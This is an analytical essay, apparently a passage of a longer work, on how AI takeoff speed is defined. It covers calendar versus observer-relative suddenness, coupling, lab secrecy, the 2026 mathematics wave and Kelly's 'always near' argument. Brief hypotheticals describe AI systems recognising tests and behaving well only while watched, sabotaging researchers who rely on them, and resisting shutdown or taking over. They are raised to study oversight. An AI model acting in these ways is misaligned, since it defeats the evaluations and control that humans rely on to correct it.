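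The two graphs hold different things fixed. Suppose both sides agree that superintelligence will arrive in 2040. The believer in slow takeoff might expect AI to transform the economy from 2034 onward, while the believer in fast takeoff expects little before 2040. In that case, Christiano's phrase is accurate. But if the believer in fast takeoff expects superintelligence in 2030, they expect the large effects four years before the believer in slow takeoff does, as Yudkowsky said. Neither graph follows from the definition of slow takeoff, which contains no dates.

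The LessWrong writer Raemon had long assumed that a "slow" takeoff meant one that took more calendar time. In September 2024 he criticized the term in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*. He weakly expected a smooth takeoff to take less time on average, because AI would be contributing to AI development throughout. He worried most that policymakers would hear "slow" and plan as if AI were a distant problem. He proposed using "smooth" and "sharp" instead, or the older "soft" and "hard". He also considered "continuous" and "discontinuous" acceptable, but thought they had too many syllables to catch on.

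In the discussion that followed, one commenter objected that "smooth" leaves out the most important quantity, the time between the first transformatively useful AI and AI that is far beyond people. If the first required 3 × 10<sup>33</sup> operations to train and the second 10<sup>34</sup>, developers might get from one to the other in a year just by building larger systems. Progress would be smooth, but the takeoff would be very short. The same commenter suggested "long duration" and "short duration", which another shortened to "long" and "short" takeoff. Others found those too easy to confuse with long and short timelines. Another suggestion was to use "rapid" or "gradual" for the takeoff and "soon" or "late" for its onset.

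"Smooth" describes how continuous progress is during a takeoff, while "short" describes how long the takeoff lasts, so neither term can replace the other. Stating the two capability thresholds and the number of months between them takes more words, but is much less likely to be misunderstood.

### One future, measured every way

In a hypothetical future, researchers have tracked AI capability on a single scale since 2026. The score rises tenfold every year until 1 March 2036, then a thousandfold over the next eight days.

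| Date | Event | World output |
|---|---|---|
| January 2031 | AI can do 20% of jobs, by value | 100 |
| January 2032 | Autonomous AI accounts for 10% of economic activity | 112 |
| January 2035 | AI can do 80% of jobs | 200 |
| 1 March 2036 | One system reaches human level and can do every job | 280 |
| 9 March 2036 | The same system far surpasses all of humanity combined | 282 |
| April 2036 | The first one-year doubling of output begins | 290 |
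| April 2037 | The doubling ends, with autonomous AI at 90% of activity | 580 |

This takeoff is fast by Bostrom's definition because it lasts eight days. It is slow by Christiano's because output doubled over the four years from January 2031 to January 2035, more than a year before the first one-year doubling began. It takes five years and two months by Davidson's thresholds, longer than the three years he expected, although the last step to superintelligence is much quicker than his estimate of one to twelve months. It is a three-year discontinuity by Grace's method because a thousandfold gain would have taken three years at the earlier pace.

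Baumann's measure gives two different lengths for the same takeoff. The share of activity due to autonomous AI takes five years and three months of calendar time to rise from 10% to 90%. Baumann also allowed for "economic time", which adjusts for the rate of growth and can be calculated, for example, by counting doublings of output. Output grows from 112 to 580 in this period, or by about 2.4 doublings, which would take some 59 years at today's growth rate.

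These results are all correct. An economist watching world output in March 2036 would see it rise from 280 to 282 during the eight days covered by Bostrom's definition. A government relying on the output test would have years of warning that something large was under way, but the part it could not reverse would take about a week.

Suppose instead that governments ban nearly all commercial use of AI until March 2036, so that output grows by only 3% a year, and that output then doubles within twelve months. AI still gains each ability on the same date, and the results for Bostrom, Davidson and Grace stay the same, but Christiano's test now gives "fast".

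### The measures in late 2026

The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) reports that the American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, up from 2.2% in the second. Output per hour in nonfarm businesses rose at an annual rate of 4.9%, the highest since 2020, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), released on 8 December.

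Single quarters are a poor guide to the trend, however. A chart in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) shows growth of 0.1% in the first quarter of 2025, 4% in the second and 0.2% by the end of the year. *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* (Mutikani, 2026) also describes quarterly productivity as volatile, and reports that economists expect large gains from AI. US productivity rose by 2.4% over the year to the third quarter. Since late 2019 it has grown by 2.3% a year, up from 1.5% in the previous business cycle and close to the 2.2% average since 1947.

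Christiano's test applies to the whole world, where growth is slowing. Hou Xintong's report for the Chinese outlet Yicai (2026) gives growth of 3.5% for 2025, and ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026) gives the International Monetary Fund's October forecast for 2026 as 3.1%. Hou also reports the Fund's view that AI investment is currently adding to demand, and that nobody yet knows whether higher productivity will follow. By Christiano's measure takeoff has not started, because at 3.1% a year world output grows by 13% in four years, far short of doubling. Even at America's 4.3%, doubling would take more than sixteen years.

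Measures of capability, by contrast, show AI systems improving faster than before, and METR's October assessment of Anthropic is one attempt to establish how much they speed up research. By Bostrom's definition, takeoff has not clearly started, because systems that outdo most people at programming and mathematics still fall short at other things. By Davidson's definition, it may have started. Anthropic's figure for the share of its research that Claude leads is 26%, which is above Davidson's 20% threshold, but the figure describes supervised work at one company, while the threshold covers jobs across the economy.

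People who say that takeoff has begun and people who say that it hasn't can therefore both be right about the facts. The gap between capability and output also affects Christiano's test. Suppose the first one-year doubling of world output begins in January 2031. For the takeoff to count as slow, a four-year doubling would have to start by January 2027, and annual growth would have to rise almost at once from about 3% to an average of 19%. Anyone who expects explosive growth by 2031 is therefore in practice predicting a fast takeoff by that test, even if AI visibly improves for many years beforehand.

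## Whether "sudden" needs an observer

Bostrom, Davidson and Christiano define takeoff in different ways, but their definitions all measure calendar speed, which is the same for every observer. Observer-relative speed compares the pace of takeoff with how fast a given person or institution can notice it, understand it and respond. By this measure, a twelve-month takeoff can be sudden for a parliament and leisurely for a programmer.

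A commenter under Raemon's post on the term "slow takeoff" thought another reader's list of takeoff properties to keep separate lacked an important one: how much faster AI gets smarter than people do. This differs from how fast an intelligence explosion goes in calendar time, or "by the stars", as the commenter put it. The two are linked by coupling, the degree to which human ability rises along with AI ability. People can use AI systems, learn from them, study their internals and share what they find. The commenter thought this was close to what Hanson had argued in 2008.

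If coupling is weak, people stay roughly where they are, and whether takeoff looks like a jump depends on its calendar speed. People may keep up with a takeoff that is very quick in calendar time if coupling is strong, and the dispute is then about something else, such as the size of the largest single step in capability. The commenter expected an advanced AI to think in ways alien to people, which would make coupling weak and FOOM fast and sharp from the human point of view.

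The same commenter guessed that Christiano might disagree about this. During the gradual part of a takeoff, people might learn so much about directing and checking AI that the later, much faster part, which would overwhelm them today, would seem slow. The guess may be wrong about Christiano, but the idea is coherent. Someone who has driven for ten years finds 110 km/h on a motorway unremarkable, but the same speed would have terrified them in their first lesson.

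A measure can also use human speed as its baseline without depending on who is watching. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, asks how far physical technology would advance in one calendar year, counted in years of progress at the old human pace. That pace is a historical average, so everyone should calculate the same answer.

### The case for a relative definition

The argument that suddenness depends on an observer has two premises and a conclusion:

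1. A jump in AI capability matters because it outruns people's response.
2. Response times differ between people and institutions.
3. So whether a jump is sudden depends on who has to respond.

The first premise explains much of the interest in takeoff speed. A reader of *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* remarked that people had come to treat "slow takeoff" as grounds for optimism, since it would leave time to fix things. Another commenter under the same post includes the human response in the definition, timing takeoff from "wakeup", when AI has become capable enough that senior people in government realize what is coming, to the first group of AI systems that could take over the world if they wanted to. The length of this period matters for planning because governments might do unprecedented things during it. The commenter concedes that both ends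 are vague and depend on more than AI, for example on who is in government and how well institutions could fight a rogue system. Two countries facing the same AI could therefore have takeoffs of different lengths.

An event can outrun any response without being sudden. If astronomers announced that an asteroid too large to deflect would hit the Earth in forty years, no response would be quick enough, but few people would call the impact sudden. A change can also be sudden when no one needs to respond, as when a chess program goes from beginner to world champion overnight. Forecasters have reason to care about jumps regardless of response times, because a sharp break ruins their extrapolations.

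The second premise is obviously true, but it matters only for takeoffs between two extremes. Almost no one could respond in time to a takeoff of ten minutes, while almost everyone could respond in time to one that took two hundred years. Between those extremes, it depends on the response. An engineer might stop a training run in an hour, but a treaty can take several years to negotiate.

Some current forecasts fall inside that range. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Christiano predicted very rapid progress, with a potential takeover by AIs within six to twelve months, and called for a pause. That timeline starts on the day of the prediction and leaves open how long the whole rise takes. But anyone who has to respond cares mainly about the time remaining. Six to twelve months could be enough for a company to change how it tests its models, but it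 is very little for a parliament that has not begun to draft a law.

The conclusion also assumes that "sudden" should mean whatever makes sudden events dangerous, a premise that can be rejected. A 25-kilogram suitcase has the same mass whoever picks it up, though it is too heavy for a small child and manageable for a porter. Weighing it in kilograms doesn't stop parents from seeing that their child needs help with it. Similarly, a takeoff's calendar speed doesn't depend on the observer, even though whether it is too fast to respond to does.

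The relation between them fits in one line. A rise outruns an observer when

d + r > T

where d is the delay before the observer notices, r is the time the observer then needs to respond, and T is how long the rise takes by the calendar. Someone who knows only T can describe the curve but can't tell who will be too late. Someone who knows only d and r can't tell either.

"Sudden" needs an observer when it is used as a warning, but not when it describes a graph. People have used FOOM in both ways from the start, since Yudkowsky's explanation of the term already compared the system with "anything else around". They mostly mean it as a warning, so they should be able to say who they think will react too late.

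### Three objections

Even if suddenness is relative to an observer, it can still be a matter of fact. A bridge with four meters of clearance is too low for a 4.2-meter truck and high enough for a car, whatever either driver thinks. Similarly, a company whose AI has just overtaken the rest of the world might truthfully say that its engineers had seen it coming for a year, but the takeoff would still be sudden for a government that had a week's warning.

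Calling a takeoff "sudden" causes problems when the speaker leaves the observer out or picks a convenient one afterwards. A usable claim names both the observer and the action in advance, such as "The national regulator will not be able to order a shutdown before the system can resist one." People might dispute the evidence for this claim, but they couldn't avoid it by changing the observer.

One reader of Raemon's post pointed out that even a hard takeoff is incremental from the AI's own perspective. By that standard, hardly any takeoff would be sudden. The reader's main worry was that "soft", "smooth" and "gradual" suggest ordinary people would have time to find their bearings and exert control, when the same takeoff might look very abrupt to them.

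Which observer's response time matters depends on what has to be done. If any one of several people can stop a system, the quickest person's response time matters. For example, if a laboratory can switch off its own model within an hour, the rise is manageable for everyone, as long as the laboratory notices the danger and wants to stop. When everyone has to act together, the slowest response time matters, so if five companies and two governments must all agree to stop, it is that of whichever takes longest. Two people can therefore agree about every property of the AI and still disagree about whether a one-year takeoff is too fast, because one is thinking of a laboratory switching off its own model and the other of getting all seven parties to agree.

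The last objection is harder to answer. However fast AI moves, elections come at fixed intervals, factories take months or years to build, and people sleep about a third of the time. The calendar therefore looks like the natural measure for everybody.

The objection holds for elections, factories and sleep, but it only shows that r is hard to reduce for some observers, and an observer whose r can't be reduced is the easiest to outrun. It does refute a careless version of the relative view, in which a person with AI that works ten times as fast has ten times as long. Suppose a legislature needs 24 months to pass a law, with 6 for analysis and drafting and 18 for hearings, votes and notice periods. If AI makes analysis and drafting ten times faster, the 6 months shrink to 0.6 and the total to 18.6. Even if that work were instant, 18 months would remain. The legislature could shorten them by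 adopting emergency rules, but that is a political decision that faster software doesn't make easier.

### A twelve-month rise

As an illustration, suppose that one AI system's capability doubles every month for twelve months and then levels off. On some agreed scale it ends 4,096 times as capable as it began. Three observers learn of the rise on the first day:

- A legislature needs 24 months to pass a law that would restrain the system.
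- A safety team at the laboratory needs one month to find and correct a fault.
- An outside researcher wants to build a reliable test for a dangerous ability. The work would once have taken thirty months, but the researcher now works ten times faster with AI and needs three.

| Observer | Time needed | Responses completed before the rise ends | Growth in capability during one response |
|---|---|---|---|
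| Legislature | 24 months | 0 | 4,096-fold |
| Researcher | 3 months | 4 | 8-fold |
| Laboratory team | 1 month | 12 | 2-fold |

By the inequality, the rise outruns the legislature but not the laboratory team or the researcher. The last column shows, however, that each time the researcher finishes a test, the system is eight times as capable as when the work began. The laboratory team is always correcting the system as it was a month ago. Response time alone therefore can't settle whether the researcher has kept up, because that also depends on whether a test that works on the weaker system still works on the stronger one. If the stronger system can recognize the test and behave well while it lasts, the researcher's four tests are obsolete.

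Now suppose that the laboratory tells nobody outside until the end of the tenth month. The system improves at the same rate as before, and the researcher works just as fast, so r is still three months. But d is now ten months, and the total of thirteen is more than twelve. The rise is now too fast for the researcher, while nothing has changed for the laboratory team.

Preparation can shorten an institution's response time. A legislature that had already given a regulator the power to halt training might respond in a week instead of 24 months. The law would have taken just as long to pass, but most of that time would have come before the rise began. For slow institutions, preparing early is probably the only way to keep up with a one-year takeoff, and it requires them to act when they have the least evidence that they need to.

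### Varying the coupling

The researcher's tenfold speedup is an example of coupling, but it stayed constant through the year. In practice, AI that improves every month might also help people more every month.

One simple model of this is H = A<sup>c</sup>, where H is human ability, A is AI capability, and c measures how strongly the two are coupled. Both H and A start at 1. Human ability keeps pace with AI when c is 1 and stays fixed when c is 0. The results after twelve doublings of A are as follows.

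| Human ability | c | AI capability | Human ability with AI's help | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps pace | 1 | 4,096 | 4,096 | 1-fold |
| Lags | 0.5 | 4,096 | 64 | 64-fold |
| Stays fixed | 0 | 4,096 | 1 | 4,096-fold |

Calendar speed is the same in all three rows. People who kept pace would see no jump relative to themselves. Ray Kurzweil's "event horizon", past which an observer cannot see, would presumably recede as they approached it. In the middle row, people double their ability every two months, far faster than they ever have, and still end the year 64 times behind AI. Even a slight lag adds up over time. With c at 0.9, AI's lead is only about 2.3-fold after one year, but after five years of monthly doublings it is also 64-fold.

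AI can increase how much a person produces without increasing how much they can check. A single number hides this difference, which matters a great deal for safety because people need to be able to check a flawed AI's work to correct it. An engineer who accepts a thousand lines of working code from an AI system every hour is very productive, but may understand less of the program than before. The commenter who introduced coupling made a similar point, that learning to align AI with human aims is extremely hard in the cases that matter and need not advance along with AI's other abilities.

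Ability borrowed from AI may also be unavailable when people need it most. If the researcher's speed comes from an AI system that has started to sabotage its users, the researcher has to choose between working at the old pace and trusting a system that may be sabotaging the work. The test then takes thirty months again instead of three, or its length becomes impossible to estimate. It therefore matters whether people have learned from AI or only used it, because they keep what they have learned when they turn it off.

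Companies or governments could also impose coupling. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) presents a model of AI research in which people divide their time between implementing ideas, judging experiments and overseeing AI agents. It then proposes a version with "pacing", which gives people extra work because they must understand the research and remain accountable for it. Such a rule would narrow AI's lead partly by slowing AI down, so it would lengthen T as well as raise c. If only one company followed the rule, it might fall behind the others.

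### Secrecy

The laboratory that kept quiet for ten months is an extreme case of a common practice. A company can improve a system in small, regular steps and publish only the last one. The public and the company then have accurate but different graphs of the same progress. The public's graph has two points with a large jump between them, while the company's has a point for every month and rises gradually.

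DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo is the usual example. In October 2015 it beat the European champion, Fan Hui, five games to none, and DeepMind kept the result private until January 2016. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, four games to one. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) describes the view from outside, in which Go AI went within a year from never having won a match against the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the best. Inside the company, a chart of the program's playing strength over the same period might well have looked smooth.

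Researchers had already published most of the techniques, including the neural networks and a method of searching through possible moves by random sampling. Programs that used the search method could play reasonably well by 2009. If the count starts there, Go AI took about eight years to far surpass the best humans. The public didn't know that one team had combined the techniques, or how well the resulting program played.

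Secrecy explains only part of the shock. AlphaGo went from the bottom of the professional ranks to the top in one year, which was fast even to someone working at DeepMind, since human players need many years for the same climb. A disclosure requirement would have given Lee Sedol a few more months to prepare, but it wouldn't have slowed the program's improvement.

This is a practical reason to distinguish a jump in capability from a jump in what outsiders know. Reporting rules reduce d but don't change T. If a company's AI improves steadily over a year, a duty to report every month lets outsiders see gradual progress instead of a sudden jump. If it improves a thousandfold in one week, the same duty gives them at most a week's notice. Transparency lets people use more of the available time, and a pause adds to that time, so the two do different things even though their advocates sometimes seem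 to be offering rival solutions.

Secrecy might also spread beyond the companies. In September, Willison (2026) quoted the mathematician Terence Tao, who observed that even a rumor that someone is working on a problem could now set off a huge AI-powered effort to finish it first. Tao wrote that researchers may have reason to stop sharing promising directions at all. If they do, more results will arrive without warning, including those that people have been working toward for years.

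### For whom was mathematics sudden?

Mathematics in 2026 is a hard case because there are reasons to judge suddenness both by the calendar and by what observers experience. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them, and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a single year was four.

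Thirty-two problems solved in six months is a rate of 64 a year, compared with an average of less than one a year over the preceding 34 years. Measured by the calendar, the change was fast and abrupt, regardless of anyone's response time. A mathematician who had been in a coma since May would wake to find the same 32 problems solved. Anyone who holds that suddenness is always relative to an observer has to explain why this change wasn't sudden.

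But the count doesn't show who could have done anything about it, and that varied a great deal. OpenAI published much of the new mathematics in a single release on 6 October. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company had posed about 4,000 major open problems to its model and released results on 372. OpenAI classed 63% of these as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that the model was internal and unreleased, and that nearly every result came from one AI agent given one prompt. The people running the model presumably saw the results accumulate, while everyone else got them in one day, so part of the shock of 6 October was of the AlphaGo kind.

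People who followed the subject closely had some warning that something large might happen soon, but they didn't know what or when. On 3 August, Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) described AI's success with problems posed by Paul Erdős and mathematicians' efforts to work out what it meant for everything else. On 22 September, two weeks before the release, Auffinger (2026) wrote in *Open problems, open mathematics* that nobody could predict where mathematicians would be in two years "or even three months".

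Others had expected slower progress. In Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, an interview from before the wave, the mathematician Daniel Litt said that models had not really solved problems that require creativity. He also doubted that removing small obstacles, such as having to find a particular lemma in a paper, would speed up research much if the hard part was having a good idea. His view was reasonable given the evidence he had.

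Two days after the release, the group blog Proofs and Prompts began collecting mathematicians' first thoughts in *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). Xiaolei Wu woke on the last day of a week-long holiday in China to many messages with the same PDF attached. The PDF's group theory section contained solutions to almost all the major open problems in Wu's field. Wu had expected this to happen, but perhaps a year later. An error of one year is very good for a technology forecast, but with a more accurate one, Wu might have chosen different problems.

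Wu reacted mainly to the timing. Tim Santens, who had thought one of the results pure science fiction, was surprised that it could happen at all. Henry Bradford described events as having moved so far ahead of mathematicians that they could not even tell how to begin working out a response. People can be unable to respond even to something they saw coming, just as those in the path of a hurricane may know its arrival time to within an hour and still be unable to move their houses.

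Henry Wilton expected that going through the proofs would take months, and said that mathematicians had no time to prepare for so large a release. Leech and colleagues report that each result used about three hours of computing on average. All 372 would have taken roughly 1,100 hours, or six and a half weeks, if run one after another, but they could have finished in an afternoon if run in parallel. An afternoon is far shorter than the months Wilton expected, though producing a proof and reading one properly are different tasks.

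People in training take the longest to respond. Bradford worried most about the next generation, because becoming able to contribute at all takes so much time and effort. A student three years into a five-year doctorate on one of the 32 problems would need more than six months to learn a new specialty, and a university would need even longer to redesign the degree.

For most people none of this applied. On 20 November, Anthropic's Levent Alpöge, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. In Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* (2026), published twelve days later, the columnist wrote that math had died last week, "Or was it the week before?", and couldn't remember whether the news had come from Reddit, Twitter or a blog. By the calendar, the proof came as suddenly for the columnist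 as for any number theorist. But the columnist didn't need to do anything by a particular date, so it makes little sense to ask whether the proof came too fast for them. The economy also had little to respond to after the October release. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for any of the 372 results, though he expected some to follow if mathematicians came to understand the ideas.

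Being late is also worse in mathematics than it was in Go. djbinder points out that Go players can keep competing with one another however strong the machines become, whereas a proved theorem stays proved. A mathematician who catches up with the methods a year from now will find the old problems already solved.

The evidence on coupling is mixed. Roman Sauer, another contributor to Proofs and Prompts, recognized one of his favorite techniques in OpenAI's solutions to two seemingly unrelated problems. So at least some of the new proofs use techniques that specialists already know, and these proofs should be relatively quick to learn from. Sahai (2026), in *We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians*, was less hopeful about the pace of learning. He remembered fellow students who could understand new mathematics but took much longer than the best in the class. Almost all of them eventually gave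 up on research careers. He expected every mathematician to have the same experience soon.

Sahai's students were lagging, in the sense of the middle row of the table, and the course moved on before they could catch up. The same could happen to a whole field. Suppose, for illustration, that specialists can digest 40 of the new papers a month. They would finish OpenAI's 372 in a little over nine months. If a release of the same size arrived every six months, that would average 62 new papers a month, and the backlog would grow by 22 a month. Mathematicians could also hand the reading to AI, an option Aaronson mentions without enthusiasm. That would clear the backlog, but the mathematicians would be no closer to understanding the papers.

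## The argument that the jump always lies ahead

After OpenAI's October release, a mathematician could reasonably have expected an even larger wave to follow. According to a twenty-year-old argument, everyone on a rising curve is in this position, because the steep part always seems to be just ahead and nobody ever reaches it.

The technology writer Kevin Kelly made the argument in 2006 in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, an essay on his blog, The Technium. He was responding to *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), in which the inventor Ray Kurzweil used "singularity" for a future period, expected around 2045, when technology changes so quickly that it transforms human life irreversibly. The idea is broader than FOOM, since it concerns technology in general and doesn't require one AI system to pull ahead of everything else. But both involve a curve that seems to shoot upward, and Kelly's argument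 would apply whatever the curve measures.

Kelly gave two arguments for calling the singularity a "traveling mirage", one about a chart in Kurzweil's book and the other about exponential growth.

### A chart that always ends today

Kurzweil's chart, "Countdown to Singularity", plots milestones from the origin of life to the personal computer. The horizontal axis shows how many years ago each one happened, and the vertical axis shows how many years passed before the next. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step along them is a factor of ten. The points fall near a straight line. The gaps shrink from two billion years, between the first life and complex cells, to fourteen years, between the personal computer and the World Wide Web.

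The line stopped about thirty years before the book came out. In Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005), the blogger Kevin Drum extended it to the previous month and found that major inventions should by then have been arriving about a week apart. Kelly added that the view would have been much the same at almost any earlier date. If Benjamin Franklin had drawn the chart in 1800, it would have put the singularity in 1800. (Franklin died in 1790, but anyone else alive at the time would do.)

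The chart behaves this way because its horizontal axis shows years before the present on a logarithmic scale. The period from 1 to 10 years ago gets as much room as the period from 10 to 100 years ago, and the axis never reaches zero. If each gap between events is a fixed fraction of the time left until today, infinitely many events have to fit in before today, whatever date the person drawing the chart chooses as "today".

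A graph of this type slopes toward a singularity at the present only if its list has more events close to the present. People's lists usually do, but Kelly went too far when he wrote that any such graph shows a singularity now, because events exactly fifty years apart would produce a horizontal line. An uneven list can create the slope even when nothing has accelerated. If important inventions had arrived once a year for a thousand years, a historian might list every one from the last decade, one in ten from the rest of the last century, and one in a hundred from the rest of the millennium. The gaps between listed inventions would shrink from 100 years to 10 to 1, and the chart would appear to show acceleration toward the year of writing. A historian with the same habits, working two centuries earlier, would have drawn the same curve leading up to their own time.

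Kurzweil also plotted fifteen lists from different sources to show that the line didn't depend on his own choice of events. The physicist Theodore Modis, who had collected the data, objected in *The Singularity Myth* (2006) that the lists were not independent. Modis had guessed one list himself and supplied the dates for another, and the fifteenth was an average of thirteen of the others.

Kurzweil told Drum by email that nobody can validly extend a line on such a chart, because a logarithmic axis of time before the present can't continue into the future. He had only wanted to show that progress had sped up in the past. He was right about the axis, but that also means the chart can't support any date for the singularity. Kurzweil based his own date mainly on trends in computing power, so Kelly's objection to the chart does little to weaken that forecast.

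### The same view from every point

Kelly's other argument doesn't depend on the chart. He claimed that an exponential curve looks the same from every point on it, and the proof takes two lines. Let t be time counted in doublings, and let A be the starting level:

f(t) = A × 2<sup>t</sup>

f(t + s) = A × 2<sup>t + s</sup> = 2<sup>s</sup> × f(t)

Moving s doublings along the curve multiplies every value by 2<sup>s</sup>. If the observer there also makes the units on the vertical axis 2<sup>s</sup> times larger, the curve looks exactly the same as before.

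A quantity that doubles every year grows 1,024-fold in ten years, so a thousandfold rise is always about ten years away. An observer in 2006 expects one by 2016, and an observer in 2016 expects another by 2026. This interval is the same everywhere on the curve, so someone waiting to reach a part where it is shorter will never get there.

The blogger amitp (2005) called exponential curves "scale-free" for this reason. A commenter, Keith Duggar, objected that in mathematics the term means having no natural scale, whereas an exponential has one, its doubling time. The doubling time is what people in a takeoff would most want to know. A bank balance growing at 1% a year and an AI system doubling in capability every month each follow a curve that looks the same from every point on it, but a thousandfold rise is always about 700 years away for the balance and ten months away for the AI system.

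The same property undermines the idea of a "knee" in the curve. In 2005 Kurzweil wrote that technology was beginning to reach the knee, which he defined as the stage when an exponential trend becomes noticeable, shortly before it turns explosive. Modis drew one exponential function four times, enlarging the vertical scale each time. The knee seems to be at time 70 in the first drawing and at time 7 in the last.

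The apparent knee of an exponential curve depends on where the chart stops. If something doubles every year, then on a linear chart it stays below 1% of the chart's height until the last seven years shown. Any such trend plotted up to the present will therefore seem to have taken off recently. The investor Steve Jurvetson, whom amitp quotes, noted that if the chart is drawn again five years later, the knee will have moved forward five years. The knee in such a chart is therefore not evidence that a takeoff is beginning.

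### Altman's smooth curve

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the best-known recent version of the argument in his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*. He wrote that exponential progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards", although it is one smooth curve. He expected living through it to feel "impressive but manageable".

Altman's description fits an exponential better the further the observer looks ahead and back. With yearly doubling, the gain over the next ten years is 1,024 times the gain over the last ten, but the gain over the next year is only twice last year's, and the gain over the next month is about 6% larger than last month's. The curve is never vertical at the observer's own position, which is probably part of why people can live through such growth without feeling a sudden jump.

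But in his essay, Altman also imagined AI doing a decade's worth of research in a year or a month, and said the rate of progress would then "obviously be quite different". If the doubling time shrinks, progress no longer follows one steady exponential, so the curve looks different from later points and the two-line proof doesn't apply.

His essay also opens by claiming that humanity is "past the event horizon" and that takeoff has started. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he went further in July 2026, when he said on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity." It is hard to see how the shape of the curve could justify either statement, since no point on a smooth exponential differs from any other. He must have been thinking of something that AI can now do.

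The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* that Altman was trying to convince readers that everything would be fine, when by default it would not be. A smooth curve is not reassuring, because it can still lead to a terrible outcome.

### Kurzweil's event horizon

Kurzweil answered Kelly in May 2006 in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* (Kurzweil, 2006). He granted much of the argument, agreeing that exponential growth is smooth and looks the same everywhere, and that the singularity is not a discrete event. But he denied that he had ever meant a point where growth becomes infinite. He compared the singularity to the event horizon of a black hole, the boundary from inside which not even light can escape. Conditions there are extreme but finite, and the horizon is special because an observer outside can't see past it.

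Kelly's mirage is more like the horizon at sea, which stays about five kilometers from a person on the deck of a small boat, however far the boat sails. A spaceship can cross the horizon of a black hole, which doesn't retreat. If the black hole is large enough, the crew will notice nothing unusual as they cross, though they can never come back. On Kurzweil's metaphor, then, people could pass the point that matters without feeling a jump.

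Which horizon is the better comparison depends on whether people's own abilities keep pace with AI. If they don't, the limit of what people can foresee stops receding. Kurzweil expected people to merge with their machines, and he wrote in his book that the coming changes would look to "unenhanced" humans like a tear in the fabric of history.

Kurzweil also had a reply that doesn't depend on physics. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, doubled three times, from 10,000 nodes to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later, three more doublings took the internet from 10 million nodes to 80 million. The two periods look identical on a logarithmic chart, but the second had far larger effects on the world.

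The difference comes from comparing the network with the world's population, which the curve doesn't show. At 80,000 nodes, there was roughly one for every 60,000 people, and at 80 million, about one for every 75. The network had grown a thousandfold while the population had grown by perhaps a fifth. A commenter on amitp's post proposed defining the knee this way, as the point where a technology starts to affect most people's daily lives. This definition is vague, but it doesn't depend on how the chart is drawn.

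### Where the argument breaks

Applied to AI, Kelly's argument comes to this:

1. AI capability grows exponentially.
2. An exponential curve looks the same from every point on it.
3. So the steep part always lies ahead of the observer.
4. The feared jump is the steep part of the curve.
5. So the jump always lies ahead, and nobody ever reaches it.

Premise 1 is an empirical claim and may be false. AI capability could grow faster than exponentially or level off, and in either case the curve would look different from different points along it. In his essay on three schools of thought about the singularity, Yudkowsky (2007) distinguished "Accelerating Change", which in its strong form expects smooth and typically exponential curves, from the "Intelligence Explosion". Kelly's argument is aimed at the former and has much less force against someone who expects AI to change the growth rate itself.

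Premise 2 is a theorem, and step 3 follows from it as long as "steep" means steep compared with the observer's current point on the curve. The problem is in premise 4, where "the jump" has two meanings. It can mean the part of the curve that looks steep from the observer's current point, which moves ahead as the observer does. People who worry about FOOM instead mean a rise far past human capability. Human capability is a fixed level, or nearly so, and an exponential that continues for long enough will rise far past it.

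The table shows both meanings for an AI system that doubles in capability every year. The system starts at 1, and the best human researcher, working without AI, stays at 1,024.

| Year | AI capability | When it will be a thousand times higher | AI compared with the best researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Year 10 | 1/1,024 |
| 5 | 32 | Year 15 | 1/32 |
| 10 | 1,024 | Year 20 | Equal |
| 15 | 32,768 | Year 25 | 32 times as capable |
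| 20 | 1,048,576 | Year 30 | 1,024 times as capable |

The third column shows Kelly's mirage, which is always ten years ahead. The last column rises without a break from far below the researcher's level to far above it. An observer in year 20 who says that the big rise is still to come is right about the third column, but by then AI has outperformed every human researcher for ten years.

Kurzweil made the same point with a parable about a lake. The owner wants to keep lily pads from covering it, and goes on vacation when they cover less than 1%. A few weeks later, the pads have doubled seven times and cover the whole lake. Each doubling is like the one before, so no day is mathematically special, but the growth still kills the fish because the lake has a fixed size.

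Kelly's conclusion holds when the standard of comparison rises with the curve, as it would for people who kept pace with AI, or for a company that measures its AI only against competitors who improve at the same rate. It fails when the standard is only weakly coupled to the curve, and we can't tell from the properties of exponentials whether people are keeping up.

Kelly has since given up part of his argument that the singularity will always stay out of reach. After he reissued the essay in early 2026, a reader objected that the argument works for smooth exponentials but not for phase transitions, in which the rules change abruptly while the underlying quantity changes smoothly. Water that cools by one degree an hour, for example, still freezes at a particular moment. In a reply, evidently his, Kelly agreed that he had conflated the two ("I plead guilty") and added that a phase transition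 could come "any day now".

### A threshold passed in 2026

The AI test ARC-AGI-3 is a recent example of a fixed threshold (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026). It consists of unfamiliar puzzles, similar to video games, that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules, including what counts as winning. The score depends on how many moves the player needs compared with people who are also new to the game. The foundation tested about 500 members of the public to set the human standard, and people could solve every puzzle. In March 2026 the leading AI models scored below 1%.

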